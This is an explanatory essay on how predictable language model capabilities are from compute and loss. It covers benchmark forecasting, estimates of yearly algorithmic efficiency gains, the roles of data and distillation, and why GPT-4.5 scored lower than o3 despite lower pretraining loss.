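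Using the Brier score did not make performance predictable again, although it had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results the year before. A score can therefore rise without a visible jump and still be hard to forecast.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, but for any given probability on the correct option, those on the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude. Nobody knew whether such detailed trends would hold for larger models.

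### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) compared models of 36 sizes, from 11 architectures, over five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores followed a fairly smooth S-curve. In the later paper on this work, Owen (2024) extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the same step as from 10^26 to 10^27 operations. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Eighteen points is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval. Errors on separate tasks evidently partly cancel in the combined score, but that doesn't help someone worried about one particular ability.

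One way to reduce the error is to use a loss measured on the task itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the usual power laws for loss could not accurately model scores on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of small models and forecast scores in two steps. They first predicted the loss on a task from the model's size and the amount of training data, then converted that loss into accuracy.

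*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) supports using task-specific measures. It took scores from the first 80,000 steps of a training run and predicted the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The typical error was 5.9 points with general loss, 5.5 with compute, and 2.4 with measures based on expert solutions to each task. This is easier than forecasting a new model's scores, since only the length of training changes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens, which an average would hide.

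All these methods need a regular trend, and many tasks don't have one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

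Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were designed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which offered the models a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend emerged over a wider range of losses. So the 39 percent figure depends partly on experimental design, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may raise it.

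### Does the same loss mean the same scores?

Predicting scores from loss assumes that two models with the same loss will get the same scores. Whether they do depends partly on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, the test of choosing the best ending. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better. On another test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training collection looked better.

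The link between loss and ability is stronger when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested different ways of stretching a limited supply of text and found that its models all fell on one curve of benchmark results against loss, whatever their size.

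*SMELT* (2026) reports an apparent exception. Its models are mixtures of experts that pass text through the same layers more than once. The researchers used 96 ordinary models to estimate the score expected at each loss, and the new models scored higher than this estimate. The gap grew with model size, and at the 1.6-billion-parameter scale it was largest on symbolic problems. If this holds for much larger models, a compute multiplier measured only by loss would understate the benefit of such an architecture.

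### When forecasts of scores work

Forecasts of scores have been most reliable when the large and small models belonged to the same family, the small models already scored above chance, and the extrapolation was modest. OpenAI's programming forecast was a large extrapolation, spanning a thousandfold increase in compute, but it met the other two conditions unusually well because OpenAI controlled the training of every model and chose problems that all of them could sometimes solve.

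Accurate predictions also depend on tuning the small models carefully. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they found no visible law to extend. With 256 combinations, the fitted law was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to bad settings, so the effect of poor tuning can be mistaken for the effect of size. Even with good tuning, small errors compound as the curve is extended.

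Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, explain why the family matters so much. They used about 100 public models instead of training their own. Across eight common benchmarks, a single general-ability measure accounted for nearly 80 percent of the differences between models, and three measures for about 97 percent. With one measure S instead of several, their equations are

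S = θ log C + ν

ln(score / (1 − score)) = βS + α

θ and ν depend on the model family, while β and α depend on the test. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the left side of the second equation. A family that scores 40 percent at 10^24 operations will then score 64 percent at 10^25, 83 at 10^26 and 93 at 10^27. A family with the same slope and a compute multiplier of 4 would already score 55 percent at 10^24. An outsider who knows C but not the values for the new family can't tell which score to expect.

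Using many models also helps predict apparent jumps in ability, because it fills the gaps between model sizes. Ruan and colleagues found that several "emergent" abilities followed a smooth S-curve, and predicted them from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. But this prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed.

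The same pattern extends to time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the training algorithm hardly changes between sizes. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families, but flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little text for its size. Correcting for this with a method based on Chinchilla's formula made the line fit better. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, so this is weaker evidence about real work.

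Training after pretraining also makes test scores harder to predict. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model did as well, on average, as the finished model on the multiple-choice parts of exams, so a forecast for one was nearly a forecast for the other. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that this still roughly holds for knowledge tests. But on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions, base models score far below the best finished models built with the same pretraining compute.

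They therefore estimated the score a developer can attain instead of the average model's score. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of finished models should exceed. At 10^24 operations, that score was 83 percent for following instructions, 56 percent for MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54 percent for the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

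The researchers tested whether the lines held over time by drawing them from models of one period and checking them against models of the next, usually three months later, within the same range of compute. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent. On hard mathematics, more than the expected 2 percent of newer models scored above the line. Developers were getting higher scores from the same pretraining compute, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low within months.

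## How much less compute the same result needs each year

The yearly compute multiplier is the factor by which better training methods cut the compute needed for the same result each year. If it is 3, a result that took 10^27 operations last year takes a third of that now. Published estimates for language models range from less than 2 to about 60. Much of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things. Some used loss and others used benchmark scores, and some measured progress at the frontier while others measured how fast other developers catch up.

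### Retraining old image classifiers

The most direct method is to fix a result and count the operations that successive algorithms need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) for the image classifiers that Cotra later relied on. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test photographs. They trained AlexNet and its successors, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each network needed to reach the target.

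GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet for the same result. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, an average gain of 1.7-fold a year since AlexNet. It used half as many operations per pass through the photographs and needed 22 times fewer passes.

The measured gain depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. Progress on other tasks was faster. In translation, the Transformer needed 61 times fewer operations to match a system from three years earlier.

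This method can't measure anything until somebody has reached the target. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's early game-playing program, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They therefore thought that progress in image recognition had been greater than 44-fold.

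### Adding time to a scaling law

Retraining many old language models at modern sizes would cost too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, instead collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection. They took Chinchilla's formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

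L = A/(N × e^(gY))^a + B/(D × e^(hY))^b

Here Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates in the effectiveness of parameters and text. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The preferred version of the formula leaves out the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it precisely.

The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gives 7.8 months, or 2.9-fold. People usually quote the result as "three times a year". The 95 percent interval for the preferred version runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold per year.

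The yearly gain, compounded from 2014 to 2023, comes to about 22,000-fold. Over the same period, the physical compute used in large runs grew about a million-fold. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that their result was not compelling evidence that a tiny model with modern methods could match a huge older one.

The formula also assumes that all developers have the same algorithms at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill had shown that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth might be up to nine times slower. Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

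### Using benchmark scores instead of loss

Loss on old text collections says little about reinforcement learning or about newer abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a score that combines many benchmarks, the same method that underlies the ECI. They assumed that

S = k × ln(F) + b

where S is a model's score, F its training operations, k the benefit of extra compute, and b the quality of its algorithms and data.

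The difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved together, so a simple fit can't easily tell k from b. The researchers therefore estimated k within model families, where the recipe stays the same and only the size changes. Three generations of Meta's Llama gave an average of 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every model, and among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score then falls each year by a factor of

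e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

or about six.

The estimate of k comes from only 12 models. The first Llama family alone gives a rate of about 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50. If extra compute helped little within a family, the method attributes more of the later progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different.

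The best available score rose by about 0.55 a year in the same units. So on the central estimate, it would still have risen about half as fast if compute had stayed constant.

### Catching up with a level already reached

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a known level of ability falls. It covers models released from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. The average fall, weighted by Scher's judgement of which levels had the best data, is 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the title. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall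 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so running it takes extra compute, which offsets some of the saving from training.

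Matching a result is easier than reaching it first, because the second developer knows that it is possible, can often read how the first developer did it, and can train on the first model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, was trained on BERT's outputs and kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. That is a multiplier of more than 30 for a developer who already has BERT. A developer starting from nothing would have to train BERT first, and would use about 103 percent of BERT's training compute in total.

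For the same reason, distillation helps much less at the frontier. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest model took 10^25 operations can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but can't use it to reach higher abilities with another 10^25. The first run at 10^27 has no stronger model to distill from. A rate of 16 or 60 is therefore of little use in predicting how good that run will be, though it helps considerably in predicting how soon others could match it.

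One critic objected that Scher's figure came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a level is inefficient, the next one to reach it makes progress look faster than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later, apparently with far less compute, but the methods that made the difference were not developed in that week.

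Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the original claim was wrong. The results still vary widely, with a rate of 2 at some levels and 30,000 at one. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and a fifth of the compute, which at face value is a rate of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. The longer series are more believable. At roughly the level GPT-4 was first to reach, the compute needed fell about ninefold a year over 28 months.

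### Taking a modern model apart

These estimates give a rate but don't show which inventions produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much each component contributed to the 22,000-fold gain. In a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

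| Change from old to new | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the internal numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | below 1.05 |

Multiplying such figures overstates their combined effect. When the researchers replaced four components together, they expected a 3.55-fold difference and measured 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. All their changes combined, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain in small models. Adding generous estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total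 to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

Transformer with 2017-era parts: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. Setting the two curves equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C operations:

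multiplier = 7.7 × 10^(−5) × C^0.328

This gives about 6 at 10^15 operations, 29 at 10^17 and 1,400 at 1.3 × 10^22, which the researchers take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. For the same two architectures, it gives roughly 55,000 at 10^27.

The second change that depends on scale is the move from Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute to Chinchilla's. At the 2023 budget, the reconstruction looks like this:

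| Source of gain | Multiplier | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the old split | 352 | 72% |
| Old split to Chinchilla's split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions could account for that gap.

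Errors in the extrapolation could also change the total. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better than these curves suggest, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done so for LSTMs. The finding that a few changes account for most of the total is more certain than the total itself, because it held in all the tests of different exponents.

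### Progress without new inventions

If this account is right, a steady yearly rate of improvement doesn't require a steady supply of new algorithms. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their runs. If the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew tenfold by 2025 because the runs were larger, Ho and colleagues' 2024 method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms hadn't changed since 2018.

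The rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with mixtures of experts. The models' multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same reconstruction to estimate the gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. From 2017 to 2025, the gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and most of it would have come from the transformer itself. Because small runs would benefit less from new algorithms, a legal cap on the size of training runs might stay effective for longer than the usual threefold figure implies.

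### Why a multiplier from small runs may be wrong at 10^27

No developer can afford to test every idea in a run of 10^27 operations, so developers try ideas at small scales and extrapolate, which magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 1.5 at 10^20 operations and 1.8 at 10^22. If the growth continues at the same pace, which it might not, the multiplier at 10^27 is 2.8. If the second measurement is off by up to 10 percent in either direction, the multiplier at 10^27 could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.0.

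These numbers are unsettled even for a common technique like mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues treat its multiplier as a constant 2. Forethought cites one paper that found a multiplier of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that found 20 at 10^20. In both papers, the multiplier kept growing with compute. If those papers are right, the gain at 10^27 could be much larger than a small test would show.

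Other methods get worse with scale. Filtering out low-quality text clearly helps small models, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, suggests that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a developer who drops a method after a disappointing small test never learns how it would have performed in a large run. Testing at several scales and checking whether the multiplier changes reduces the risk, but it takes more compute and still leaves a long extrapolation to 10^27 operations.

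### Better data and distillation

In the newsletter, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for the same result falls tenfold a year, counting all training methods together, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But both models are transformers, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that gap. Much of the gain may come from better training text, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress".

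Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing losses would have been unfair when the models learned from different text.

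Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 3.7, and switching from the oldest text to the newest cut it by a factor of 12.0. Most of the improvement in the text came from better selection, since GPT-2's successors could draw on scrapes of the whole web and use classifiers trained to pick out useful pages. Switching both recipe and text cut the compute by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying 3.7 by 12.0 would give 44, so these gains overlap too.

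Patel and Han doubt that the same proportions hold at the frontier. A small model can learn less, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which can absorb almost everything. A developer that filters heavily may also run out of text and have to repeat it. Many improvements to the training recipe matter mainly because they keep a huge run from failing, which a small experiment can't show. Their result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on these benchmarks than models trained on the older web text, but a programming test might have reversed that order.

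Byrnes also thinks data matters more than most people assume. By his estimate, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, come to less than tenfold in total. His check is nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, which is 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as follows:

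6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. If they are roughly right, only the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. That happens to be the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was higher, at about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their peak speed, and moving to a larger cluster lowers this to 40 percent until engineers restore it to 60. The company may count the restored speed as a multiplier of 1.5 while also counting the new chips at full value. A prediction based on the number of operations should leave this gain out, because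 the engineers only made the same operations finish sooner.

A critic of Byrnes's post replied that published recipes show larger gains than he allows. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of techniques that were never tested by Gundlach and colleagues, whose study stops in 2023, too early to cover most of them. The critic credited one of these techniques, an optimizer called Muon, with a multiplier of about 2 by itself. The critic also compared model families on HellaSwag, the test of choosing the best ending. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of their compute. Gopher did so without distillation and despite being trained with Kaplan and colleagues' inefficient split.

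Byrnes answered that the training text could explain this as well. DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books as the two open families. The published comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the families differ in both text and training methods. But it does show that two developers can differ by a factor of ten at equal compute, which a yearly average hides, and that the older model can be more efficient.

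The evidence that better data reduces the compute needed is strongest for small models and benchmark scores, where Patel and Han changed one thing at a time. For the largest models, the evidence is indirect. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, and Epoch AI notes that abilities rose over a year in which training compute hardly grew. Better data or new training methods can explain that rise, but architectures whose benefits depend on scale can't.

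Distillation and synthetic data also make the yearly gain harder to measure, because a student model's algorithm looks more efficient than it is when the teacher model's compute isn't counted. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 analysis and still found that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year, which suggests that distillation doesn't explain all of the gain. However, developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

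### What 10^27 operations are worth three years later

If algorithms improve so that the same result needs r times less compute each year, a run of 10^27 operations three years from now will have an effective compute of 10^27 × r^3, meaning that today's algorithms would need that many operations to match it. Matching today's 10^27 run in three years would take 10^27 / r^3 operations.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Effective compute of a later 10^27 run | Operations to match an earlier 10^27 run |
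|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 16 | Catching up, median | 4.1 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 60 | Catching up, weighted average | 2.2 × 10^32 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

The third column applies mainly to the first two rows, since those rates describe the frontier. The score equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts them into abilities. With k at 0.168, a multiplier of 27 adds 0.55 to the score, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A multiplier of 216 adds 0.90, about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. So the difference between threefold and sixfold a year matters, but the difference in scores is much smaller than the difference in operations.

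The last two rows belong with the fourth column, because they describe how fast others catch up. Even for catching up, three years at 60-fold a year is hard to believe. It would let someone reproduce a 10^27 model with 4.6 × 10^21 operations, about a seventieth of what GPT-3 took. One Blackwell chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that in under eight weeks. Scher measured the fastest rates over periods of months, and nothing shows that they last for years. Three years at the ninefold rate for GPT-4's level would reduce the requirement to 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is much more plausible.

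At these rates, a legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations also soon stops corresponding to the same abilities. An ability that first took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after ten months if it falls 16-fold a year.

An effective compute of 2.2 × 10^32 operations is far more than anyone could run with the older algorithm. The cluster of 100,000 chips that finishes 10^27 operations in 116 days would need about 68,000 years. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best split of compute between model size and data would also require 20 quadrillion tokens, 400 times as many as at 10^27.

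We also can't convert these equivalents into a useful forecast of loss. The same formula gives a loss of 1.840 for 2.7 × 10^28 operations and 1.822 for 2.2 × 10^32. The second run is 8,000 times as large, but the difference in loss is smaller than the uncertainty about the formula's floor. Multipliers measured on benchmarks include gains from better data and reinforcement learning, which can raise scores without lowering the loss on ordinary text.

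Sometimes no amount of compute would let an older algorithm match a newer one's result, because the older algorithm stops improving first. Gundlach and colleagues note that the multiplier is then undefined. Yudkowsky raised the same objection to Cotra's forecast. Fitting a power law can't resolve this objection, because the curve always gives a finite number of operations, whether or not the older algorithm could actually reach the result.

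## GPT-4.5 and o3: more pretraining against more reinforcement learning

In early 2025 OpenAI released two models that used extra compute in different ways. GPT-4.5, released in February, was pretrained with much more compute than GPT-4. o3, released in April, started from a base model about as good as the one behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model of 2024, but received far more reinforcement learning than OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text, but o3 scored much higher on benchmarks, so a forecaster who ranked the two by loss would have gotten their benchmark order wrong.

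### GPT-4.5

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of three. Epoch AI's figure is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about three times its figure for GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the model's developers, quotes one of them as saying that OpenAI treats "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". By that rule, the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be a tenfold increase, to 2.1 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI rates its figure as low precision, so either could be right. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the run probably cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent training Grok 4.

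Expectations for GPT-4.5 were high. Many people had expected OpenAI to release a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI believes GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build it. The developers had seen the loss forecasts for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come true. In the same discussion, one developer said that a lower loss makes a model more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

The results disappointed many people. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, found that GPT-4.5 could complete longer tasks than GPT-4o but shorter ones than o1 or the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet vs GPT-4.5 Comparison* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens, 25 times the price of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same week and beat GPT-4.5 on seven of eight benchmarks. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper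 model, and Epoch AI gives both it and GPT-4.5 a score of 137 on the ECI. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer interface that July.

### o1 and o3

Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

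OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to a chart it showed at the launch. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4. Epoch AI puts o3's total compute at less than three times GPT-4's, or below about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, o3 used no more than the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 and less than a third of the higher one.

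### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Developers use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known numerical answer. The model attempts a task several times, the checker scores the final answers, and the training program then gives each attempt a weight. A positive weight makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely.

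In a simple version, the weight on each attempt is its score minus the average for the group. If 2 of 8 attempts at a problem succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves sometimes, and a better base model can start on harder ones.

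Reinforcement learning makes habits that tend to lead to right answers more common, even though the checker doesn't grade the reasoning. A model may start to check its results, or to abandon an approach that isn't working. These habits matter most in long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets the whole solution right 36 percent of the time. If it learns to catch and repair four out of five of its mistakes, it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the whole solution right 82 percent of the time, without any added knowledge of mathematics.

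Reinforcement learning can provide much less feedback than pretraining for the same amount of compute. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes another 6, for a total of 8, compared with 6 in pretraining. Pretraining also gives the model a correct answer to compare with at every token, whereas an attempt of 10,000 tokens may produce only one pass or fail. The supply of tasks is also limited. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10^26 operations are enough for about 12.5 billion attempts of that length. At 64 attempts per problem, and using each problem ten times, the developer would need about 20 million problems. Redwood Research thought in May 2025 that the supply of useful tasks was limiting reinforcement learning more than the supply of chips.

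It is an open question whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly brings out ones the base model already had. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, leans towards the second view, describing the other methods in modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining. The weights in the example give this view some support, since a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. But once it solves the easier problems reliably, it can start to solve some harder ones, so the limit on what it can learn can move during training. How far it can move matters for forecasting, because if it can't move far, the loss of the base model would still limit what the finished model can do.

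### Lower loss, lower score

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) compares loss with capability for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance.

The table gives Kaplan's figures as they appear in a Chinese-language account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column adds Epoch AI's ECI scores. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

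| Model | Loss of the base model | ECI, Anthropic's version | ECI, Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

OpenAI measured its models' losses on its own internal code, and Anthropic used different text and different units, so the two sets of losses aren't comparable. Anthropic's version of the ECI includes some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. But its scores differ from Epoch AI's by no more than about two points for all seven models, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the pattern.

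GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, which means that it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 0.416, compared with 0.406 for o3. But GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, a gap equal to about ten months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best reasoning models.

The loss describes the base model before any reinforcement learning, so o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss by definition if they share a base model, as they presumably do. The figures show that models with equally good base models can differ by more than 20 points. They don't show whether reinforcement learning changed o1's predictions of text, because nobody published the loss of the finished model.

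There is no strong reason to expect reinforcement learning to lower the loss on ordinary text. Real text contains wrong answers, abandoned arguments and arbitrary choices, and a good predictor gives all of them suitable probabilities. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards answers that score well, which doesn't help it predict arbitrary choices such as an OpenAI engineer's variable names. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that letting the model reason first, in a chain of thought, does not reduce the loss either.

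The three Claude models have losses that are equal to three decimal places, so they probably had the same base model or very similar ones. Changes to later training added about 3 points between June and October 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering, scored nearly 8 points higher than the October model.

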